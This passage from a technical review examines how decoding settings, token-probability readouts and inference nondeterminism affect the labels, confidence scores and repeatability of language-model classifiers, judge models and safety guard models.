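| Written label, treated as certain | 72.4% | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Majority of ten samples at T = 0.5 | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
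| Label, then stated confidence in per cent | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Label, then stated confidence in words | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Written label, then a true-or-false check | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Total probability of each full label | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Probability of one-letter codes | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |

In the true-or-false check, the software shows the model its own answer and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. This readout and the last two in the table use token probabilities, and all three separate right labels from wrong ones much better than samples or stated confidence do.

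Sampling did poorly because it gives many items a confidence of exactly 100%, even though the model's probabilities for them differ. A label with probability 0.80 at T = 1 has probability 0.94 at T = 0.5, so all ten samples agree on it 54% of the time. For a label with probability 0.95 at T = 1, they agree 97% of the time. Cook and Song tested only ten samples at T = 0.5, and more samples or a higher temperature might do better.

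Confidence that the model stated in words had the lowest calibration error of all the methods tested, but a lower AUROC than any readout that uses token probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have an AUROC of 0.5. This happens if it is right 72% of the time and always reports 72% confidence, because every item gets the same score. Someone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer needs a high AUROC, and can often correct poor calibration afterwards with a small labelled set.

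One-letter codes need only one step of computation, but in both output formats they lowered mean accuracy, by 3 to 6 percentage points. The loss varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B lost less than one point in plain text, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 49% to 34%.

Scoring full labels takes more computation, which Cook and Song reduce by arranging the labels in a tree. Labels that begin with the same tokens share a path until they diverge. Suppose the only labels are "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", and each word is one token. Both labels start with "card", and only "estimate" can follow "delivery", so the software can score the choice between "arrival" and "delivery" and skip the other tokens. Skipping them removed 88% to 96% of the decoding steps on the three largest label sets. Mean accuracy in plain text stayed at 72.3%, and AUROC stayed at 0.764 when the software multiplied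 the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

### Label length

Comparing total probabilities puts long labels at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense measured this effect in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, where Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when assigning topics to questions from Yahoo. Averaging over each label's tokens spread the predictions more evenly across label lengths, but the model then chose "Business & Finance" too often.

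The average fails because the later tokens of a label are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose the model gives "Health" a probability of 0.30. For "Business & Finance", it gives "Business" 0.10, "&" 0.95 and "Finance" 0.99, each given the tokens before it. The total probability of the longer label is 0.094, but its average (the geometric mean of the three token probabilities) is 0.45. The average therefore ranks "Business & Finance" above "Health", although the only token that reflects the topic has a probability of 0.10.

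Their correction estimates the model's bias toward each label regardless of the input. The software computes the same averages for five inputs with no real content, such as an empty string and "N/A". It then divides each label's average for the real question by its mean over these five inputs. If "Business & Finance" has a mean of 0.50 over the five inputs and "Health" has a mean of 0.20, the corrected scores are 0.9 and 1.5, and "Health" again scores highest.

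The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F-score over all labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Total probability | Average per token | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.7 |
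| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Mean of all eight datasets | | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 |

Averaging alone helps little. Adding the correction brings large gains when there are many labels, but it lowers the score on AG News and SST-5, where the five examples already show the model every label. Applying the correction without averaging, by dividing the total probabilities by their values on empty inputs, gave a mean score of only 15.4, because long labels have tiny probabilities on empty inputs and dividing by these inflates their scores.

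Cook and Song found almost no length effect on some of the same datasets. In plain text, scoring labels by total probability and by average probability per token gave the same mean accuracy, 72.3%. A likely reason is that their prompts list the allowed labels, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense deliberately omitted them. With "Business & Finance" in the prompt, the model doesn't have to infer that such a label exists. The models also differ, so these two studies don't establish the cause. A guard model whose prompt names two short labels resembles the cases where correcting for length did not help.

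With labels in JSON, however, averaging over all tokens reduced the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B to 50.8%, compared with 71.5% for greedy decoding. Averaging over only the decision tokens gave 71.3%, which suggests that the forced tokens caused most of the loss.

### How a fixed format distorts probabilities

Masking restricts a model's output to the allowed labels. At each step, it rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, without accounting for what the model will have to write next. Tuccio and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must write either "real disaster" or "major success" but, without restrictions, would be more likely to begin with "great" or "huge". The probabilities below are invented.

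| Allowed output | Probability of first word | Probability of second word | Total probability | Share with masking at each step | Share of all valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real disaster | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 60% | 8% |
| major success | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 40% | 92% |

Greedy decoding with masking starts with "real" because its probability, 0.03, is higher than the 0.02 for "major". Only "disaster" is allowed after "real", so masking raises its probability from 0.05 to 1. The output is therefore "real disaster", although the model assigns "major success" twelve times the probability. The last column shows the correct calculation, which divides the total probability of each allowed output by the sum of these probabilities for all allowed outputs.

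A wider beam fixes this example only if the search ranks outputs by their original probabilities. If it ranks them by the rescaled ones, it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and still returns "real disaster". When each label is a single token, masking gives the same result as the correct calculation. But the model may have given the labels very little probability before rescaling, and the rescaled numbers don't show this.

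Computing the correct shares is impractical when there are very many valid outputs, as in program code, but easy for a list of labels. Cook and Song computed them exactly with a readout based on total probability, and also tested a readout that rescales at every branch of the label tree. Both readouts had a mean accuracy of 72.3% in plain text, so this kind of distortion rarely changed the label.

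The format had a larger effect on individual items. On SST-5, whose labels are five grades of sentiment, Cook and Song compared JSON that Qwen3 14B wrote freely with JSON that the software forced into the allowed form. Forcing the format corrected a wrong or unreadable label on 7.5% of items and replaced a right label with a wrong one on 8.9%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but about one item in six changed in correctness. In plain text, forcing the label barely affected most models, although Llama 3.2 1B lost about ten points on the banking queries.

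Tuccio and colleagues deal with the problem by training the model, without correct labels, to prefer valid outputs. The training rewards outputs to which the original model assigns high probability given the input, and outputs from which the original model could reconstruct the input. The second reward discourages vague answers that would fit any text. With greedy decoding, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original ones. This average combines different measures for translation, classification and recognizing names.

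### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

Reading a label from the first-token probabilities assumes that the model would begin its answer with that label. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that this assumption could fail badly in the chat models of that time. The study used multiple-choice questions and checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option in the written answer. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate fell as the Llama 2 models grew, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 2 7B had a mismatch rate of 51.4%, and its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer but 34.9% by first token.

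Many written answers began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to choose. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but the first-token readout still recorded an option for each, which no user would have seen. An example in the prompt could also distort the readout, and it gave even Llama 2 70B a high mismatch rate. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the readout chose C about 85% of the time for that model, compared with 32% under an instruction to start with a single letter.

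Wang and colleagues recommend reading the written answer instead. Simple text matching correctly identified the chosen option in only 55% of the survey answers, so they trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled responses, and it reached 99%.

Later researchers have tried to keep the advantages of token probabilities. Cook and Song score whole labels, including the tokens that end the answer, and for JSON they supply the opening characters so that the model's next token belongs to the label. Their true-or-false check leaves the written answer unchanged and uses token probabilities only to measure confidence in it. Restricting answers to the allowed labels also makes less difference in newer models. For eight of the nine stronger models, restricting plain-text answers changed whether the answer was correct for fewer than 1% of items on every dataset. This count excludes changes from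 one wrong label to another, and the tasks gave the models little reason to refuse.

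## Repeated runs with identical settings

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but two runs with the same prompt, model and settings can still produce different labels. The token scores vary slightly between runs, mainly because the number of other requests the computer processes at the same time changes. If two labels have nearly equal scores, this variation can change which one the model chooses.

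### Why the same input can get different scores

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with three numbers:

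(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is so small next to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

The numbers inside a language model are less extreme, but models often run in formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. Adding the two fours first and then adding their sum to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

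Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, but the programs that compute a language model's token scores rarely add the results in the order they finish. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns identical results to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that a language model's outputs vary because this order changes between runs.

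The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the busier it is, the larger the batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums alone. In a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum. For example, to add 100 numbers, five cores might add 20 each, and a last step would combine the five subtotals. The numbers are then added in a different order than on a single core, so the rounding is different.

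Server load changes the batch size, which changes the order of the sums and shifts the token scores slightly. The top token usually stays the same, but if the two leading tokens are nearly tied, the shift can swap them. No information leaks from one user's request to another's. An operator who replayed exactly the same set of requests would get the same outputs, but a single user can't see or control the other requests on the server. The same problem arises on other types of processor.

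### A thousand runs at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, where Feynman's place of birth begins, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

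Small differences build up quickly over a long text. Two random runs from the 1,000 would differ at token 103 about 1.6% of the time, but somewhere in the full text at least 92% of the time. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens before giving its verdict has many tokens at which a near tie can change that verdict, while a guard model that answers with one word has only one. Once one token differs, the reasoning model generates the rest from different text. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes the same accumulation over the turns of a conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that early rounding differences in reasoning models can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

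The company then changed the software so that each sum follows the same order at every batch size. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens) all needed this change. Attention was the hardest to change because, during generation, the software usually has to split its long sums to keep the chip busy, and it chooses the number of pieces according to the load. The new version fixes the length of each piece instead. For example, it always splits a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests are in the batch. With these changes, all 1,000 runs gave the same text.

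The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU, the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens with the standard software. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-independent version and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention step, which is about 60% longer than with the standard software. The company had put little effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same method for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Didenko and colleagues put the throughput loss from deterministic serving at roughly 33%.

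### Noise in the token probabilities

Comparing output texts detects noise only when it is large enough to change which token is chosen. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly by recording token probabilities. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei accelerator. Each batch contained the question under study and 1, 3, 7 or 15 others, all from the knowledge test MMLU. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten leading tokens at each position, stopping where the texts diverged.

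For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. The difference reached 5 points for only about 1%. But most of the tokens had probabilities near zero, which left little room for variation. The variation was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the paper's abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9). It increased with batch size and was similar across models and hardware, and across four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

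The raw scores varied by about the same amount at every probability, so the pattern comes from the softmax. With two tokens, if the gap between their scores changes by a small amount δ, the probability p of either token changes by approximately

p(1 − p) × δ.

A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.8 by 1.6 points, and one of 0.99 by 0.1 points.

A classifier's reported probabilities are least stable between 0.2 and 0.8, but most labels in that range still won't flip under greedy decoding. With two labels, the same change of 0.1 can swap them only if the leading label's probability is below about 0.525. A label at 0.7 would move up or down by about two percentage points and stay in the lead. Decisions can also change when a score is close to a threshold. If a service blocks messages that score at least 0.8, a message at 0.79 can be allowed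 in one run and blocked in the next, although its most probable label never changes.

Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent this kind of flip, because it divides the margin and the noise by the same number. Fu and colleagues argue that the noise will also considerably affect text generated at temperatures above 0. This seems unlikely to hold for the repeatability of a sampled label, because if the noise is independent between runs, the chance that two runs disagree is still 2p(1 − p), where p is now the average probability.

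Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how vulnerable an output is, since the token probabilities show where the near ties are. This would take little computation for a one-token label, because the user could record the margin between the two most probable tokens and repeat only the items where it is small. If the model reasons first, the user would have to look for near ties throughout the reasoning, because the final verdict can have a wide margin in every run and still differ between runs. Fu and colleagues did not test this idea, and they ran every model on a single GPU in bfloat16. Spreading a model over several GPUs could add variation, while 32-bit numbers reduce it but take twice the memory.

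### Different words, same label

Runs that produce different texts often state the same label, which is what a classifier's users care about. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, introduced separate measures of agreement for texts and labels. The first is the share of items for which all N runs produce the same raw text, and the second is the share for which all N runs give the same answer after parsing. If five of ten runs output "B" and the other five output "The answer is B", the item counts only toward the second share. The flip rate is 1 minus the second share.

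In one experiment, labels varied between runs even though the settings should have been deterministic. Five models each did eight tasks ten times, and accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task.

Later results suggest that simple labels are much more stable than long texts. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* reports on 50 runs of three OpenAI models on finance and accounting tasks. Binary classification and sentiment labels were almost perfectly reproducible, while outputs on more complex tasks varied more.

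Individual results can change between runs even when the overall score is stable. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs with the same prompt. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so some of this variation may come from ordinary sampling.

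### How often the label changes

*Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of repeated labels. Fourteen models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, labelled 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative. According to slides about the study, titled *UD Innovation Day presentation*, each model labelled every article five times at temperature 0, using a prompt with two worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. That makes 94,500 labels.

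Each model gave between 90% and 98% of the articles the same label in all five runs. Expensive models were barely more consistent than cheap ones from the same family. However, an article that gets a second label in 5% of runs would still have a 77% chance of getting the same label all five times.

Measured agreement also depends on how unusable answers are counted. Suppose four runs label an article "positive" and one labels it "neutral", which wasn't an option. Megahed and colleagues calculate simple agreement in two ways. One drops the invalid answer, so the article counts as perfectly consistent, and the other counts the invalid answer as a disagreement. For a guard model, the second is safer if an unreadable verdict leads to a different action.

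The labels were much more repeatable than accurate. They matched the news provider's own sentiment labels 76% to 88% of the time, and some of the smallest models did better than larger ones. When Megahed and colleagues compared the labels with stock price movements, all 14 models performed at chance level.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models are deterministic at temperature 0. Megahed and colleagues cite two, including one of their own, that found they weren't, and one by Kostina and colleagues that found they were. Differences in server load, answer length and the number of borderline items could explain the conflict.

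von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey*, studied a task with many more labels. Three models sorted 5,072 answers from a German survey, in which people explained why they took part, into 22 categories. The researchers set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran every prompt twice. They measured agreement between the two runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly.

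Mistral NeMo gave identical labels in both runs. The correlation between runs was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 to 0.95 for Llama 3.2 3B, depending on the prompt. These figures can't be converted into the share of labels that changed, because the statistic is designed for numerical ratings and the 22 categories have no natural order. The prompts listed the categories in random order. If that order changed between runs, some of the variation came from the prompt.

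The researchers suggest that the software may have replaced a temperature of 0 with a very small number to avoid dividing by zero. At such a temperature, sampling could change the output only where the top tokens were nearly tied. Rounding differences would affect the same tokens, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Mistral's labels were identical across runs, but they matched the human coders' labels much less well than GPT-4o's did.

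Judge models can be just as repeatable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored responses for misalignment three times at temperature 0, and 94% of its scores were the same in all three runs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977. Its agreement with a second judge model was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so switching judges would have changed many more scores than rerunning the same one. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Haldar and Hockenmaier in which many judge models gave inconsistent judgments across repeated runs, so the result for one judge can't be assumed to hold for others.

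People don't always repeat their own labels either. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a human annotator assigned topics to the same news articles twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), Llama had an alpha of 0.99 over two rounds of 1,000 items.

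Greedy decoding seems less stable when the model under test writes a full response that a judge then labels. In Larsen's study, which used this setup, 5% to 12% of requests changed label over five runs.

### Small models on multiple-choice tests

Repeated runs with sampling turned on show how much more variation the random draw can add. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU with four options per question.

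| Model | Consistent at T = 0.3 | Consistent at T = 1 | Correct among consistent, T = 0.3 | Correct among consistent, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 34% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 81% | 83% |

The larger models were far more consistent. A small model's average accuracy showed little of its inconsistency. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at T = 0.3, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten runs was only 0.2 percentage points, yet about one question in five failed the consistency test.

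Mixtral answered almost every question consistently, but 29% of those consistent answers were wrong. Consistency was a better guide to accuracy in the small models, especially at T = 1, where fewer of their answers were consistent but those that were consistent were more often right.

Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers out of ten as evidence that a model is 99% consistent on a question. This test is too weak to show that, because a model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time would still pass 74% of the time. Confirming that a verdict is 99% repeatable would take many more than ten runs.

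### What a fixed seed, version or machine secures

A fixed seed, a fixed model version and fixed hardware each remove a different source of change, although people often treat them as interchangeable ways to make results reproducible.

| What stays fixed | What it secures | What can still change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same random draws when sampling | Small shifts in the probabilities, or a new model version |
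| Model version | The same model months later | Sampling, batch size and hardware |
| Hardware and software versions | The same arithmetic for the same batch | Sampling, batch size and a new model version |
| Batch-independent computation | The same scores at any server load | Sampling, and new hardware, software or model versions |

A seed sets the starting point of the random number generator. It has no effect under greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers. With sampling, fixing the seed removes most of the variation between runs. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "unsafe" if the number is below that label's probability. If the probability is 0.60 in one run and 0.61 in the next, the label changes only when the draw falls between the two, which happens for 1% of seeds. Without a fixed seed, the two runs would disagree about 48% of the time.

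Von der Heyde and colleagues warn that a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model between two waves of a survey, while a downloaded copy stays the same. However, a downloaded copy does not guarantee that two runs made close together will agree. In their study, Llama running on their own hardware was less repeatable than the hosted GPT-4o.

The same model can also give different results on another type of GPU or after a software update, because the order in which numbers are added may change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number of GPUs as another factor. Keeping all three constant makes a run repeatable only if the batch is also constant or the computation doesn't depend on batch size.

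If an offline test of a guard model sends the same messages in the same batches each time, the flip rate under greedy decoding can be zero. The same model may still flip on borderline messages when it runs on a live server with changing load. A realistic test would run the messages alongside varying amounts of other traffic.

Customers of a hosted service control few of these factors. Didenko and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation as saying that results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic, and they note that hosted services generally do not guarantee identical output. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* adds that Google describes its outputs as mostly deterministic and that OpenAI recommends setting a seed to reduce the variation further. Anthropic advises users to sample several times and compare the outputs, the only check that needs no access to the provider's hardware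 or software.

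## Safety classifiers and evaluation software in use

In deployed safety software, some settings that affect labels are defaults that nobody deliberately chose. A provider's default temperature can change a judge model's verdicts from run to run. Greedy decoding gives a guard model a threshold of 0.5, even when missing a harmful message is far worse than blocking a harmless one.

### A judge model with no temperature set

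Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, an open-source program for testing the safety of language models. A judge model decides whether each response passes or fails. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev's code called the judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

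A few items that the judge labels inconsistently can decide the result of a whole test. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it passes every item, and the judge passes one of the responses half the time. The model then fails half of all runs, and a developer who reran the test until the model passed would need two attempts on average. With three such items, the model passes one run in eight.

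In Tamba's 690 calls to three tiers of model from two providers, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. One or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even with a top-k of 1, which allows only the most probable token. Small shifts in the token scores between runs could explain this. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports similar changes at temperature 0 in judge models that choose the safer of two responses, and suggests that the changes may correctly reflect that the two responses are about equally safe. It recommends averaging repeated runs. An average is informative when the output is a score, but someone who has to pass or fail a model still needs a rule for close cases.

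Tamba's experiment is small and has only one author. One unstable item out of seven is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.4% to 58%. The items were also borderline, so the result doesn't show how many of aisev's ordinary verdicts would change. Tamba used seven test conditions, so each item had about 14 runs per condition if the calls were spread evenly. With that many runs, an item whose verdict changes 5% of the time would look stable about half the time. The missing temperature is a firmer finding because anyone can check it in the code.

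Research code can also leave the temperature unset, as in Larsen's study, where the Claude judge therefore ran at its provider's default.

### Settings that providers have withdrawn

Evaluators can't set the temperature to 0 on some Claude models, because Anthropic has gradually withdrawn the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, as Anthropic explains in a migration guide. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many providers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. LiteLLM, which makes similar software, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default.

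GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature, a top-p value or a request for token probabilities only if its reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". It therefore still offers token probabilities, although Proboszcz and Cichosz believed that GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to do so. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

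| Model | Can the user set a temperature? |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, but not together with top-p |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Only to the default value |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not |

The last two rows assume that OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.4 still holds. The entry for GPT-5.2 comes from *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, an OpenAI forum thread in which users compiled a table of accepted settings. In another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user reports that a request that sets a temperature but no reasoning effort works on GPT-5.4 but fails on GPT-5.5, because the two models have different default efforts.

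Older software that still sends a temperature of 0 may fail visibly or silently. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, the company confirmed that its software was still sending a temperature to a model that no longer accepted it. Users noticed because their requests failed. OpenRouter instead ignores the unsupported setting, so an evaluator who uses it could set a temperature of 0 and report it in good faith while the judge runs at its provider's default.

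Defaults can also change. In 2025, Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes*. If a judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.995 and "fail" 0.005, sampling under the old default would keep both labels and return "fail" about once in 200 runs, while the new default would keep only "pass". A test that relied on the default would have become slightly more repeatable with no change to its code.

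Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar change to reasoning effort, which was high by default on Claude Opus 5 and is medium on Opus 5.5. Users can adjust the effort but can no longer turn reasoning off. Temperature can't change the leading label of a one-token answer, but that guarantee doesn't apply to Opus 5.5 because its verdicts always depend on many earlier tokens.

Some models have also dropped methods developers used to get labels. Opus 5.5 rejects forced tool use, in which a developer makes the model answer by filling in the fields of a function call. Fable 5.1 rejects prefilled answers, in which the developer supplies the opening characters, as Cook and Song did for JSON. Opus 5.5 still supports structured outputs, which restrict the answer to a set format. They can guarantee a readable label, but not the same label each time.

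Anthropic's safety classifiers can also decline a request to Opus 5.5. The response then has a normal success code and a refusal marker, and users can choose to have another model answer instead. Software that grades harmful responses will probably trigger these classifiers more often than most software does. It needs a rule for handling missing verdicts, and it should record which model gave each verdict, because switching models effectively changes the judge.

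None of this documentation lists beam width as a decoding setting. An evaluator who wants beam search, or full control of temperature and token probabilities, will usually need to run a model on their own hardware.

### From the first token to a score

Many guard models are available for download, so their users can read the token scores. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard model that answers with "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. The software applies the softmax to the scores of these two tokens alone to get p, the probability of "unsafe". It flags the message if p is at least τ, a threshold the user can change for each request.

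Greedy decoding between the same two tokens picks "unsafe" when its score is higher, which is when p is above 0.5. It therefore gives the same verdicts as a threshold of 0.5, apart from exact ties. Temperature has no effect on this threshold, but it affects all others if the software divides the scores by T before computing p. If z is a token's score, the condition for flagging a message is then

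z(unsafe) − z(safe) ≥ T × ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

At a threshold of τ = 0.5, ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is 0, so the temperature T does not affect the label. At τ = 0.05, the logarithm is −2.94, and halving T from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.19. A user who lowers the temperature to make a guard model more repeatable could therefore make it miss more harmful messages, even though the software reads a score rather than sampling a label.

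The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let M be the cost of missing an unsafe message and F the cost of flagging a safe one. If a message is unsafe with probability p, allowing it costs p × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as in greedy decoding. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

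Suppose 100 messages each have a probability of 0.30 of being unsafe, and the penalty is 19 for a missed unsafe message and 1 for a false alarm. Greedy decoding allows all 100 and misses about 30 unsafe ones, for a total penalty of about 570. Applying a threshold of 0.05 to the score flags all 100, including about 70 safe ones, for a total of about 70. Sampling the verdict at T = 1 flags about 30 messages at random. It misses about 21 unsafe messages and flags about 21 safe ones, for a total of about 420. Sampling does better than greedy decoding here only because greedy decoding's threshold is too high, and both do much worse than using the score.

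### The settings of current guard models

Guard models differ in what their users can set. The table compares four recent ones.

| Guard model | What produces the verdict | Published setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails | Scores of "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token | Threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | A written label: safe, controversial or unsafe | Strict or loose mode |
| LLaDA-Guard | How well the text fits each label | Threshold of 0.5; three random masks per label |
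| ProbGuard | Token probabilities from the start of a response | Threshold with the best F-score on validation data |

Sampling temperature does not affect the verdicts of OpenGuardrails and LLaDA-Guard, which compute a score without generating a label. Qwen3Guard generates its verdict as text, so decoding settings can change it.

Wang and Li say that high sensitivity in OpenGuardrails means acting on weaker signs of danger, which requires a low threshold. But they also give the name "high" to the threshold of 0.7, which flags the fewest messages. An administrator who chooses "high" to get the most cautious behaviour should check which number the software uses.

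Qwen3Guard treats controversial messages as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Wang and Li report that switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised its F-score on ToxicChat, a set of real chat messages, from 68.9 to 82.8, but lowered it on the Aegis safety dataset from 91.4 to 76.0. They attribute such differences to inconsistent labelling standards. The people who label one dataset may call a message unsafe when those who label another would not, so no single mode can match both standards.

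Wang and Li also argue that users can't set a continuous threshold for Qwen3Guard, because its output begins with the word "Safety" and so the first token's scores are uninformative. But software could read the scores at the verdict, which appears later in the output. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) obtained probabilities from Qwen3Guard in *Safety Reconstructed*. Across six datasets, those probabilities ranked unsafe messages above safe ones better than those of any other guard model tested.

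LLaDA-Guard reverses the usual procedure by predicting the text from the label. It hides a random 15% of the words in the text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. If the hidden words are more probable under the second assumption, it labels the text "unsafe". By default, the software repeats this with three random choices of hidden words per label and averages the results. A different random choice could change a close verdict, and greedy decoding can't remove this variation. Using several choices instead of one improved the model's calibration.

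Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models at a threshold of 0.5, which suited some of them badly. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts and responses, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 for ranking unsafe responses above safe ones, but its F-score was 26.2. If few of its flags were wrong, it caught only about 15% of the unsafe responses. It scored most unsafe responses higher than safe ones but usually below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

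They ran the other models with the "recommended inference settings" but do not list those settings in their description. If the settings included a temperature applied before the softmax, it would have changed the scores.

### How well calibrated the scores are

Greedy decoding gives the correct label whenever the score is on the correct side of 0.5. A threshold of 0.05, however, works as intended only if about 5% of the messages with a score of 0.05 are unsafe. A guard model can therefore be accurate at a threshold of 0.5 and still have misleading scores near 0.05.

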